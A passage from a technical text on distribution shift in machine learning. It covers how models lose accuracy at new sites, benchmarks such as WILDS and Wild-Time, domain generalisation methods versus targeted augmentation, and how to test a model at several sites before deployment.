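Suppose the average distance between training places is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.30. A new place at a distance of 0.5 from its nearest match has an index of 0.25 and is inside the area. One at a distance of 1.2 has an index of 0.60 and is outside.

The size of the area depends on how the data are split for cross-validation. If they are split at random, most training places have a near-copy in another part, so the threshold is strict and the area is small. Splitting them spatially gives a larger area, but the error that applies inside it is higher. It would be a mistake to report the larger area with the lower error from random splitting. A model can also fail under familiar conditions. The African biomass model explained almost nothing beyond 100 kilometres, even for squares whose conditions were within the range of the training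 data.

*OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) compares whole regions instead of single places. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set of points into another with the least total movement. Suppose three training fields have greenness values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three fields in a new region have values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing them in order gives the smallest total difference, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. Pairing 0.2 with 0.9, 0.4 with 0.3 and 0.6 with 0.5 would give 0.9. The smallest total is a measure of how different the regions are.

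The real method penalizes each pairing of two images by a weighted sum of the difference in their content and the difference in their locations. The difference in location can be the distance on the ground or the distance between embeddings from a network such as GeoCLIP, which learned from geotagged photos what different parts of the world look like. GeoCLIP needs only coordinates, so a user can calculate this distance before collecting any images.

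Zhang and colleagues trained one model per country and made test-to-test comparisons between countries. The table shows how closely each distance tracked the loss of accuracy, as a rank correlation:

| Test data | Image content | GeoCLIP, coordinates only | Distance on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, 25 countries | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Flickr photos, 62 countries | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
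| Photos of everyday objects, 19 countries | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Geographic distance was the worst predictor of the loss in every test. The GeoCLIP distance was much better, but on the satellite images it explained only 41% of the variation in the loss. That is enough to help choose which countries to try first, but not enough to be sure that a model will work in one of them.

The distances can also help choose training data. When training was limited to 2,000 photos, models for China, Brazil and the United States did better with photos from countries close to the target by this measure than with photos from random countries. Adding more source countries helped for China but lowered accuracy for the United States, whose closest match was Canada.

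Zhang and colleagues have not tested their distance on crop or biomass maps. Like the area of applicability, it uses no labels from the new region, so it cannot detect a change in how images relate to labels. At the Virginia ash sites, for example, it could not detect that the same amount of metal has different labels at different sites.

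## Benchmark collections built from real shifts

The studies described so far are hard to compare because each used its own networks, splits and scores. A benchmark collection puts several datasets into a common format with fixed training and test sets, so anyone can try a new training method on all of them. WILDS, the source of the wheat, camera-trap, lymph-node, land-use and wealth data in earlier sections, is a good example of how to build one.

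### What WILDS requires of a dataset

Koh and colleagues chose the ten datasets with the help of specialists in each field, using three criteria. The shift had to cause a large drop in the performance of standard models. The data, the split and the metric had to reflect a real use. The training data had to make it possible to learn to cope with the shift, so every dataset has several training domains and records which domain each example came from. For example, training a network on slides from three hospitals makes it possible to find features that indicate tumour in all of them, whereas slides from one hospital don't show which colours come from the disease and which from the laboratory.

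Some benchmarks are more realistic than others. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and testing it only on night photos would be unrealistic, because any sensible developer would train on night photos too. Identifying the animal in each camera-trap photo is a more realistic test, but ecologists often want to know how many animals there are, which is a different task.

Developers also need data for choosing settings, such as when to stop training. Using the training domains may favour a model that fits them too closely, while using the test domains means they are no longer new. WILDS therefore sets aside other domains for tuning, such as 32 cameras that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Koh and colleagues found that tuning on new domains worked at least as well as tuning on familiar ones on the six datasets where they compared the two. The gain was 4.5 points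 on Camelyon17 and at most 1.2 points elsewhere. They cite an earlier study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that found the opposite, but its datasets had only a few, very different domains, such as cartoons and photos.

The table shows the ten datasets with the results of standard training:

| Dataset | Task | Domain | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
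| Camelyon17 | Find tumour in tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1 | Identify the treatment given to cells | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's biological activity | Group of molecules with a similar structure | Average precision | 34.4% | 27.2% |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads | Photography session | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
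| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | Accuracy, worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| FMoW | Identify land use | Year and region | Accuracy, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth | Country, urban or rural | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | Accuracy, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
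| Py150 | Complete computer code | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The gaps are not directly comparable, because Koh and colleagues could not calculate the in-distribution score the same way for every dataset. Four of the scores come from mixed-to-test comparisons and three from train-to-train comparisons. For CivilComments, the score is the average over all comments, and for Amazon it is the average over all reviewers. CivilComments has the largest gap in the table, but all its demographic groups are in the training data, so the gap measures unequal performance between groups rather than a drop at a new site.

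### RxRx1 and batch effects

Biologists who run very large experiments have to divide them into batches. Even when they carefully control temperature, humidity and chemical concentrations, the results differ slightly from one batch to the next. These differences are called batch effects.

RxRx1 contains 125,510 microscope images from the company Recursion, which ran the same experiment in 51 batches, each using one of four types of human cell. Recursion gave the cells 1,138 different treatments, each a short piece of RNA that reduces the activity of a particular gene, and left some cells untreated. The model has to identify which of these 1,139 conditions an image shows. The task tests whether a model can recognise a treatment's often subtle effects despite differences between batches. It has no direct use, because Recursion already knows which condition each image shows.

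The experiment's design rules out the shortcut that misled the X-ray networks. Nearly every treatment occurs in every batch, so recognising the batch gives no clue to the treatment. Accuracy falls anyway. A network trained on 33 batches scored 29.9% on 14 new ones. When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training images with images from the new batches, accuracy on the remaining test images rose to 39.8%. (Guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time.)

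The batch effect may account for less than the full ten points. Recursion photographed each well, the small container that holds one group of treated cells, in two places. In the mixed comparison, one photo of each well was available for training and the other was in the test set, so the network may have benefited from training on the same wells, not only the same batches.

As with tissue slides, correcting for batch effects can remove real biological differences. For example, cells multiply more when they have more nutrients or when the genes that control growth are more active, so correcting for nutrient differences between batches could also remove the effect of the genes.

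The low scores do not mean that the task is nearly impossible. In a 2019 competition, the best teams were almost perfectly accurate on the same test batches. They had larger images with six colour channels instead of three, used more powerful networks and combined the two photos of each well. They also used the labels of some control wells in the test batches, and they exploited the layout of the experiment. The same 277 treatments always shared a plate, and each normally occurred only once. Suppose a network gives these scores to two wells that must contain one treatment each:

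| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Well 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Well 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Taken separately, both wells look like A. But if A can occur only once, the best overall assignment is B for well 1 and A for well 2, which totals 1.3, compared with 0.7 for the reverse. Using this constraint corrects an error without improving how the network processes images, so Koh and colleagues advise against it. They also withheld the control labels. Scores on the benchmark therefore depend on its rules as well as on the difficulty of the shift.

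### Real shifts that did little harm

Koh and colleagues left datasets out of WILDS if their shifts did not clearly reduce performance, and they describe several of these. In one, models had to detect which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, appeared in photos taken from cars. A model trained on photos from New York was 87.9% accurate on other New York photos and 86.9% on photos from California. A model trained on photos from all times of day was 87.1% accurate on similar photos and 89.7% on those taken outside daytime. Earlier studies found larger losses on the same photos when models had to draw boxes around objects or outline them, so the lack of a large drop here may be due more to the easy task than to a harmless shift.

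Time also had little effect on how accurately models predicted star ratings from the text of reviews. Koh and colleagues trained one model on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and another on reviews from 2014 to 2018. When tested on the later reviews, the model trained on earlier ones was at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate in any year. The largest loss in a similar test on Yelp reviews was about 3 points. A change of product category reduced accuracy more in some cases, though many categories showed little or no loss. On reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, a model trained on four other categories was 75.2% accurate, compared with 83.0% for one trained on that category.

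Much of the apparent difference in accuracy between Yelp reviewers was due to chance. Accuracy was 71.5% overall and 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. But with only 25 test reviews per person, chance would put the 10th percentile at about 60% even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. Chance therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 15.5-point gap. It must also account for some of the gap for Amazon reviewers in the main table.

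Another excluded dataset showed large performance gaps between groups that the shift did not cause. The data came from New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy, under which police stopped pedestrians they suspected of carrying weapons. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the policy and any AI version of it, trained a model to predict which of these pedestrians had a weapon. When the model was set to find 60% of all weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians it flagged had one, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better for them (13.1%), so a lack of relevant training data did not explain the gap. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

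A genetics dataset was too unreliable to include in the benchmark, even though it often showed a drop in performance. The task was to predict where two proteins bind to DNA in new types of cell. For one protein, average precision fell from 54.1 to 42.9, but training was unstable and the model could not fit all the cell types even when it had data from each of them.

WILDS consists of datasets chosen for their large performance drops, which suits its purpose of testing methods for reducing such drops. But the collection cannot show how often real shifts do harm, because it would look the same whether Koh and colleagues had found ten harmful shifts among ten candidates or among a thousand. The excluded datasets show that some shifts are harmless, but they don't give the rate either, because the candidates were not a random sample.

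### What later collections add

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* introduced WILDS 2.0, which adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and leaves the labelled data unchanged. Unlabelled data are often available in practice. Hospitals, for example, store many more slides than pathologists have time to annotate. The other two datasets, RxRx1 and Py150, have no additions because unlabelled data are not typical of either task.

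The added data changes what a test measures. Camelyon17 gains about 600,000 patches from the test hospital, so a method can adapt to that hospital's staining before the test. This is realistic for a developer who can collect slides at the new hospital first, but not for one who needs a model that works there immediately. The 819,120 photos added to iWildCam come from 3,215 other cameras, so the test cameras are still new to the model.

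Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, built a collection in which the domains are periods of time. Models train on earlier data and predict later data. With standard training, the results were:

| Task | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Identify gender in school yearbook photos | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Identify land use (FMoW) | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Predict readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% |
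| Predict death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Identify the topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Identify the field of a research paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The average loss in these results is about 11.5 points, or 15% of the original score, although the paper's abstract gives 20%. The loss for predicting hospital deaths is especially uncertain, because the AUROC on later data had a standard deviation of 0.09 across three training runs. Performance does not always decline steadily with time. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

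Yao and colleagues also chose datasets with large performance drops for Wild-Time, but they required the drops to be gradual. They rejected a drug-discovery dataset on which the score fell from 0.724 to 0.357, because the drop was sudden. They rejected a weather dataset because a model trained only on earlier months scored 46.1%, nearly matching the 47.6% scored by a model trained on all months. We can therefore learn little from Wild-Time about sudden changes such as the software update on Scotland's mammography machines. A second kind of test in Wild-Time mimics the way developers regularly update a model as new data arrive, and scores each version on the next few periods.

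The weather data came from *Shifts* (2021), a collection that also covers machine translation and predicting how vehicles will move. In its original form, the weather dataset varies by climate as well as by time, so the small loss over a few months does not mean the whole dataset is easy. *Shifts* also tests whether a model's uncertainty is higher when its predictions are wrong. Two models may both be wrong in 10% of cases, but if one reports high uncertainty in exactly those cases, a person can check them.

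*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers tabular data, which lenders use for credit scoring and hospitals use for diagnosis. Earlier research on distribution shift had paid little attention to tables. The paper names *Shifts* and its successor as a notable exception, but only two of the successor's five tasks use tabular data. WILDS has no tabular tasks, so it is a poor guide to how shifts affect models that work from patient records, such as Epic's sepsis alert.

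### Reused test sets and pretrained models

The scores in the WILDS table are from 2021 and are a poor guide to what models can do now. Even that year, pretraining on unlabelled patches from the test hospital raised accuracy on Camelyon17 to 91.4%. In 2026, Grisi and colleagues reported up to 98.8% for pathology foundation models in a different test on Camelyon tiles. Models still show gaps on newer collections, including the roughly 20% loss in EarthShift.

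A high score on an old public test set can also be partly luck. Suppose 100 teams each test a different method on Camelyon17, and every method has a true accuracy of 70% at the test hospital. Each team reports the average of ten runs, and individual runs have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, as in standard training. The standard error of each average is then 6.4/√10 = 2.0 points. The best of 100 such averages would typically be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the leading method would score about 75% without being any better than the rest.

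More runs would reduce this error, but they would not show whether a method happens to suit one hospital's slides. Koh and colleagues ask developers to use the test set only for their final evaluation and warn that results at a single hospital may not hold at others. They were stricter with the genetics data, rejecting a proposed split with liver as its only test tissue, partly because they did not want to rely on a single cell type. For one protein, the training runs that did better on the tuning cells tended to do worse on liver, so a separate shifted set does not guarantee good tuning.

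A pretrained model may already have seen the test data. Koh and colleagues avoided this in Py150 by putting every repository from their network's pretraining data into the training set. This requires knowing what the pretraining data were. MegaDetector's training images are not public, which is one reason they left it out of their standard iWildCam models. WILDS also has a separate leaderboard for methods that use outside data. This keeps the comparison of training methods fair but does not show whether the outside data include the test examples.

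Tests based on time are especially vulnerable to the effects of pretraining. FMoW's "future" is 2016 and 2017, and Wild-Time's later headlines date from after 2015. A model pretrained on web text or satellite images from the 2020s may have learned about those years even if its training data didn't include the exact test examples. Its score would then no longer measure how well it performs on a period its training data didn't cover.

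## Whether methods that work on synthetic shifts help on real ones

Data with real shifts, like those in WILDS, is expensive to collect, so researchers often develop and test methods on artificial shifts. They add noise or fog to photographs, change the colours of handwritten digits, or train a model on cartoons and test it on photos. Failures are easier to study this way because the researchers know exactly what has changed.

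Results on synthetic shifts may not carry over to real sites. A model that copes well with simulated noise and fog may still do badly at a new hospital, and a training method that works on coloured digits may have no advantage over standard training when the shift is real. In medicine, ecology and remote sensing, there is more direct evidence about whether training methods carry over than about whether robustness to simulated corruptions does.

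### Simulated corruptions as a guide to real robustness

The claim that simulated corruptions predict real robustness poorly comes from research on ImageNet, a large collection of web photos showing 1,000 kinds of object. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as blur, artificial snow and adversarial examples (images with tiny changes calculated to mislead a model). Others used unmodified images from a different source, such as ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. People are about equally accurate on the original and new test sets, but models do worse on the new one.

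Taori and colleagues compared the models by effective robustness, which adjusts for each model's original accuracy and is also the measure used in EarthShift. The correlation between effective robustness to simulated corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one explained about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05.

A model can gain effective robustness and still do worse on shifted data. Models trained to resist adversarial examples were unusually consistent across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. But the training lowered their general accuracy so much that, among networks of one common design, they did 8.5 points worse on the difficult frames than networks without it.

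Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several real shifts, and it did not help reliably. One model trained on 300 million additional images reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness.

Simulated corruptions can still be useful. A few of them, such as changes in brightness, predicted real robustness better than the average did, and a simulation can help when it matches the real problem. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training on artificially blurred images improved performance on real blurry ones. But testing on noisy copies of old images cannot replace testing at a new site.

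### Simulated defects in satellite images

The evidence for satellite models is less direct. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 artificial corruptions, including cloud, haze and rotation, to high-resolution images. When naming the type of scene, five models pretrained mainly by reconstructing hidden parts of images lost 12 to 29 points of accuracy on average, while models pretrained by matching images with text lost 5 to 8. The difference was smaller when the models had to label every pixel, with losses of 9 to 10 points for the first group and 5 to 8 for the second.

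In EarthShift, where the region, period or sensor really changed, geospatial models did around 20% worse whatever their training method. If scores on synthetic shifts predicted robustness to real ones, the type of pretraining should have mattered here too. This casts doubt on the scores' predictive value but does not refute it, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and sets of models.

*RSPDBench* shows that robustness to one simulated defect does not even predict robustness to another. It bases the strength of its defects on the specifications of real satellites. On one land-use dataset, the model DINOv3-Sat lost 81% of its original score under severe loss of resolution but only 0.5% under a severe brightness error. Another model, RAMEN, lost 16% and 17.5% respectively. On four of the five datasets, the ranking of foundation models by sensitivity to resolution was nearly the reverse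 of their ranking by sensitivity to brightness. An average over many defects therefore depends heavily on which defects the benchmark includes.

Simulated defects can also be much larger than real ones. The mildest misalignment between colour bands in the benchmark is 0.3 pixels, but the typical misalignment in delivered images from the Sentinel-2 satellites was 0.02 to 0.05 pixels.

Developers can train models to handle defects they expect. Retraining only the final classifier on degraded images cut the average loss caused by severe noise from 15.6% to 3.7%. The loss caused by reduced resolution fell from 52% to 20%, and probably remained that high because some of the missing detail couldn't be recovered. The classifiers were tested on the same kinds of defect they were retrained on, so these results don't show robustness to unexpected ones.

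Neither benchmark includes a real change of region or sensor, so neither can provide a satellite equivalent of the 0.24 correlation. However, Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard photo dataset but consistently reduced it on real satellite data.

### CORAL, IRM and Group DRO in the field

Many training methods try to make use of the fact that training data come from several domains. Koh and colleagues tested three of them on WILDS:

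- CORAL adds a penalty when the network's internal features have different averages or covariances in different domains.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) adds a penalty when the best way to use the features differs between domains. Suppose dark pink suggests tumour at hospital A and healthy tissue at hospital B. No single rule about colour is best at both, so the penalty discourages the network from using colour.
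- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error in the worst training domain instead of the average error.

IRM's developers had demonstrated it on coloured digits. CORAL was originally a way of adapting to a new domain with unlabelled data, and Group DRO was meant for groups that are already in the training data. The table gives their out-of-distribution scores on WILDS, with the same measures as in the previous section:

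| Dataset | Standard training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour at a new hospital | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Cell treatments in new batches | 29.9% | 28.4% | 8.2% | 23.0% |
| Activity of new molecules | 27.2% | 17.9% | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| Wheat heads in new fields | 51.2% | – | – | 47.9% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
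| Land use, worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Wealth in new countries | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Ratings by new reviewers | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Code in new repositories | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

Standard training had the higher score in 24 of the 28 comparisons. Apart from gains on toxic comments, the only improvement was CORAL's 1.8 points at new cameras.

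The toxic-comment task is different because every demographic group appears in the training data and methods are scored on the worst group. A natural remedy is to give rare groups more weight, as Group DRO does. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM on this dataset to extra sampling of the rare groups, not to the penalties. Even a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% is far below the average accuracy of 92.2%.

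The methods may have had little advantage on synthetic shifts to carry over to real ones. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven datasets, several of them artificial or stylised, and used it to compare nine algorithms. Standard training, when carefully implemented, matched or beat the others on every dataset.

Adding unlabelled data helped in some cases. WILDS 2.0 tested methods that align features between domains, train on a model's own predictions, or pretrain without labels. These had limited success overall, although pretraining raised accuracy at the new hospital to 91.4%. The benefit of pretraining varies by task. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained network also scored 91.4% at the new hospital, but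 its macro F1 at new cameras was 31.2, hardly better than standard training.

### Better networks and larger pretrained models

Better network designs have not reliably helped with practical tasks either. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%. Among those above 70%, every 10 additional points on ImageNet went with these gains:

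| Task | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Proteins in cells | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 |
| Leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Eye disease from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

For eye disease, varying the colour and geometry of the training images added about 3 points, far more than a newer network did. However, Fang and colleagues trained on images from each task and, for camera traps, tested on the same cameras, so their results show whether progress on a popular benchmark carries over to other tasks, not whether it carries over to new sites.

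Larger pretrained models may help more than domain generalisation methods. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2026) introduces DSGR, a land-use dataset for testing models across world regions. Recent domain generalisation methods all performed about equally poorly on it. Standard training combined with CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, beat even the newest of them.

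This result supports starting from a strong pretrained model, but it does not show that standard training is the best way to adapt one. CLIP's training data may also have included images of the test regions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk for web-scale collections.

### Augmentations aimed at a known cause

Methods have worked much better when their designers knew what differed between sites. Gao and colleagues tested augmentations (changes to the training images) that each targeted one known difference. For images of tissue slides, they randomly varied the strength of the two dyes. For camera-trap photos, they cut out animals and pasted them onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. Each method got the same number of tuning runs.

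| Training method | New hospital, accuracy | New cameras, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.2% | 30.2 |
| CORAL | 62.3% | 30.3 |
| IRM | 62.4% | 27.8 |
| RandAugment (general random changes) | 75.3% | 33.3 |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5% | 36.5 |

The hospital results are averages over 20 runs, so the 25-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain at new cameras is smaller, and the score there is still far below the 50.2 the same networks reached at familiar cameras.

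Gao and colleagues explain the gains by dividing the features of an image into four kinds. In a camera-trap photo, these could be:

| | Differs between cameras | Does not depend on the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to identify the species | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | The animal's own appearance |
| Does not help | The exact arrangement of trees | The direction the animal faces |

The arrangement of trees in a camera's view is unrelated to species in general, but with only a few cameras it will match certain species by chance. If the only two cameras that photograph elephants both have a forked tree in view, a network can learn to associate forked trees with elephants. Even a million more photos from the same cameras would not break that link, because the tree would be in all of them.

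Flipping the images does not help either, since it changes only the direction the animal faces. Methods such as CORAL discourage a model from using anything that differs between cameras, including the habitat. But habitat helps identify the animal, since African elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests, and the background may be the best evidence when the animal is blurred. Pasting animals onto other backgrounds from suitable cameras changes the trees but roughly keeps the habitat.

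To test this explanation, Gao and colleagues also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, whether or not the species occurred there. Macro F1 at new cameras fell from 36.5 to 34.7. Pasting bird calls onto recordings from any region, instead of the same region, lowered macro F1 from 37.8 to 33.7. In both cases, pasting onto any background still beat training without augmentation, so removing the misleading details accounts for most of the gain, and keeping the habitat adds to it.

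They also proved a version of the argument for a simple linear model with unlimited data from each training domain. Let D be the number of training domains and p the number of features that differ between domains. Let C be the additional error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores all p features. Then:

- Without augmentation, the additional error is at least C × (1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p.
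- If an augmentation randomises all the features that differ between domains, the additional error is exactly C, however many domains there are.
- If an augmentation randomises only the misleading ones, the additional error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once there are enough domains.

Suppose there are 250 training domains and, as in the paper's simulations, 5 useful and 500 misleading features. Without augmentation, the additional error is at least (1 − 250/505)C, or about 50% of C. With the targeted augmentation, the paper's formula gives at most about 3% of C. Real networks are not linear and nobody can count the features in a photo, so these figures illustrate the argument and do not predict the gain at any real site.

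Targeted augmentation adds less to a strong pretrained model. When Gao and colleagues used it to fine-tune a large version of CLIP, it raised accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1% and macro F1 at new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5. Even without augmentation, CLIP scored well above the smaller networks on both tasks.

The approach also requires someone to know the cause and have a way to vary it. Pasting animals, for example, requires their outlines. Wang and colleagues offer a more general method, which splits an image into waves of different widths. The strengths of the waves mostly carry colour and texture, and their positions determine where the edges are. The method mixes the wave strengths of two images from different sites, keeps the wave positions from the training image, and blends in some of the other image's pixels.

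This method scored 96.3% at the new hospital, more than stain variation had, though the pretrained network already scored 91.4% there without the mixing. At new cameras it scored 36.3, about the same as pasting animals. The method requires unlabelled images from the target domain, and it is less general than it seems because it works best when sites differ in colour and texture. Blending pixels without mixing the wave strengths reduced accuracy at the hospital to 69.8%. The fine-tuned pathology models also relied on knowledge of the cause, since SPECTRA's training compared the same tissue under different stains and scanners.

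### Whether poor tuning explains the failures

Methods such as IRM are very sensitive to their settings, so a poor score may reflect bad tuning. This explains some of the WILDS results. IRM had a macro F1 of 15.1 at new cameras in the original tests and 27.8 in those of Gao and colleagues. But standard training scored 30.2 in the Gao tests, so better tuning seems to have removed most of IRM's disadvantage without making it better than standard training.

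A new method can also look better than it is if the baseline is poorly tuned. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that standard training averaged 53.0% accuracy across four camera-trap locations in an existing result and 48.6% in its own reproduction. This 4.4-point difference is larger than the gap between the existing result and any of the 11 other methods in the table.

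Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A developer has no labels from a hospital that has not yet used the model, so a method that works only with settings chosen on test data would be of little use there. The three methods did not help in WILDS, even though it provides separate domains for tuning.

### Whether the benchmarks are at fault

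A more serious objection is that many benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift these methods are meant to handle. On many of them, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern would not appear if shortcuts learned from the training data lowered accuracy on the test data. If so, standard training may outperform these methods only because its shortcuts still work on the test data.

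Suppose models are trained to classify coloured digits. Colour matches the label for 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in another, while shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every domain. In training, a model that uses only colour is more accurate than one that uses only shape. If colour matches the label for 85% of test images, the colour model is also more accurate on the test, at 85% against 75%. If colour matches for only 10%, its accuracy is 10%, while the shape model's is still 75%. A benchmark with only the first test would favour the model that relies on the colour shortcut.

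*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that existing methods did poorly when colour had the opposite meaning in the test domain. When a training domain also had the reversed colours, their scores in that test domain were much closer to their scores in the other domains. The choice of domains can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

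An average can also hide harmful shifts that are present in a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of similar test examples where accuracy on the line does not hold, and found some. Because they searched for failures, their result does not show how often a typical user would encounter them.

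Harmful shortcuts also occur in real data. In the pneumonia study, models trained on the most lopsided hospital data did best on pooled images from the training hospitals and worst at a third hospital. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen as criticising the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. A benchmark without such shortcuts would give no reason to doubt that assumption.

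But this objection cannot explain the results at the new hospital in Camelyon17. Stain colour clearly did harm there, since randomising it raised accuracy by 25 points. CORAL and IRM could have improved accuracy by ignoring it, yet both did slightly worse than standard training. A more likely explanation is that three training hospitals provide too little information to separate misleading differences from useful ones, whereas randomising colour drew on existing knowledge of how laboratories stain tissue.

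Recent work on satellite images suggests that existing records can supply some of this information. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) point out that most methods for geographic shifts sort images into groups such as continents and ignore their coordinates, which are often available. They report that their own method, which uses the coordinates, makes models more robust to changes of location.

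## Testing a model at several sites before deployment

No training method reliably prevents a drop in performance at a new site, so someone has to test the model there or at similar sites. A useful test starts with a written description of the intended sites, including their equipment and the people, animals or land they cover. "Scottish screening centres with Hologic machines" is specific enough for a reader to judge whether the test sites are suitable, but "breast screening" is too vague.

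Data from test sites must stay out of training. Developers with data from five hospitals can leave out each hospital in turn, train on the other four, and test on the one left out. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) recommends this rotation because it shows how much performance varies between hospitals. Developers usually then train the final model on all five hospitals. The five scores evaluate the training method rather than this final model, which still needs external validation at a sixth hospital.

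### What to record and decide in advance

The mammography trials showed that a software update on an X-ray machine can matter more than a change of hospital, so a test should record the model and software version of every device. Image headers often contain this information, but Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) warn in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* that some header fields are filled in inconsistently and others use a manufacturer's private format. Image processing is even harder to track, because the algorithms have several settings and some suppliers adjust them to suit local preferences. Goldring and colleagues advise developers to test each category of equipment and patient where they can, and otherwise to state which categories the model is valid for.

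Researchers can also use these records to find shortcuts that a model relies on. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays from several sites with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, weight and other personal characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on hospital details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance.

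Developers should also fix the decision threshold before they see the test results. If they choose the best threshold for each site afterwards, they report a sensitivity that no hospital could have achieved on its first day. They can still allow for local adjustment by fixing a rule instead of a number. For example, each site could use its first 2,000 screens to find the threshold that flags 6% of women, then test the model and the adjustment together on later screens.

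Finally, the report should give a result for each site. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, recommends this because a pooled average can hide a failure at one site. Suppose a model finds 360 of 400 cancers at a large hospital and 35 of 50 at a small one. Its pooled sensitivity is 88%, but its sensitivity at the small hospital is 70%.

### How many cancers a test needs

The number of cases needed to estimate sensitivity is roughly

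n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable error and 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 90% and an error of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 cancers. At 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, about the rate in the Grampian data, a service has to screen some 17,400 women to find that many. It needs this number for each device that it wants to assess separately.

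The calculation assumes that the cancers are independent, that they are typical of those at the site, and that the researchers know about all of them, including those that appear between screening rounds. If sensitivity is really 80%, the same precision requires 246 cancers. Van Calster and colleagues cite a similar rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group.

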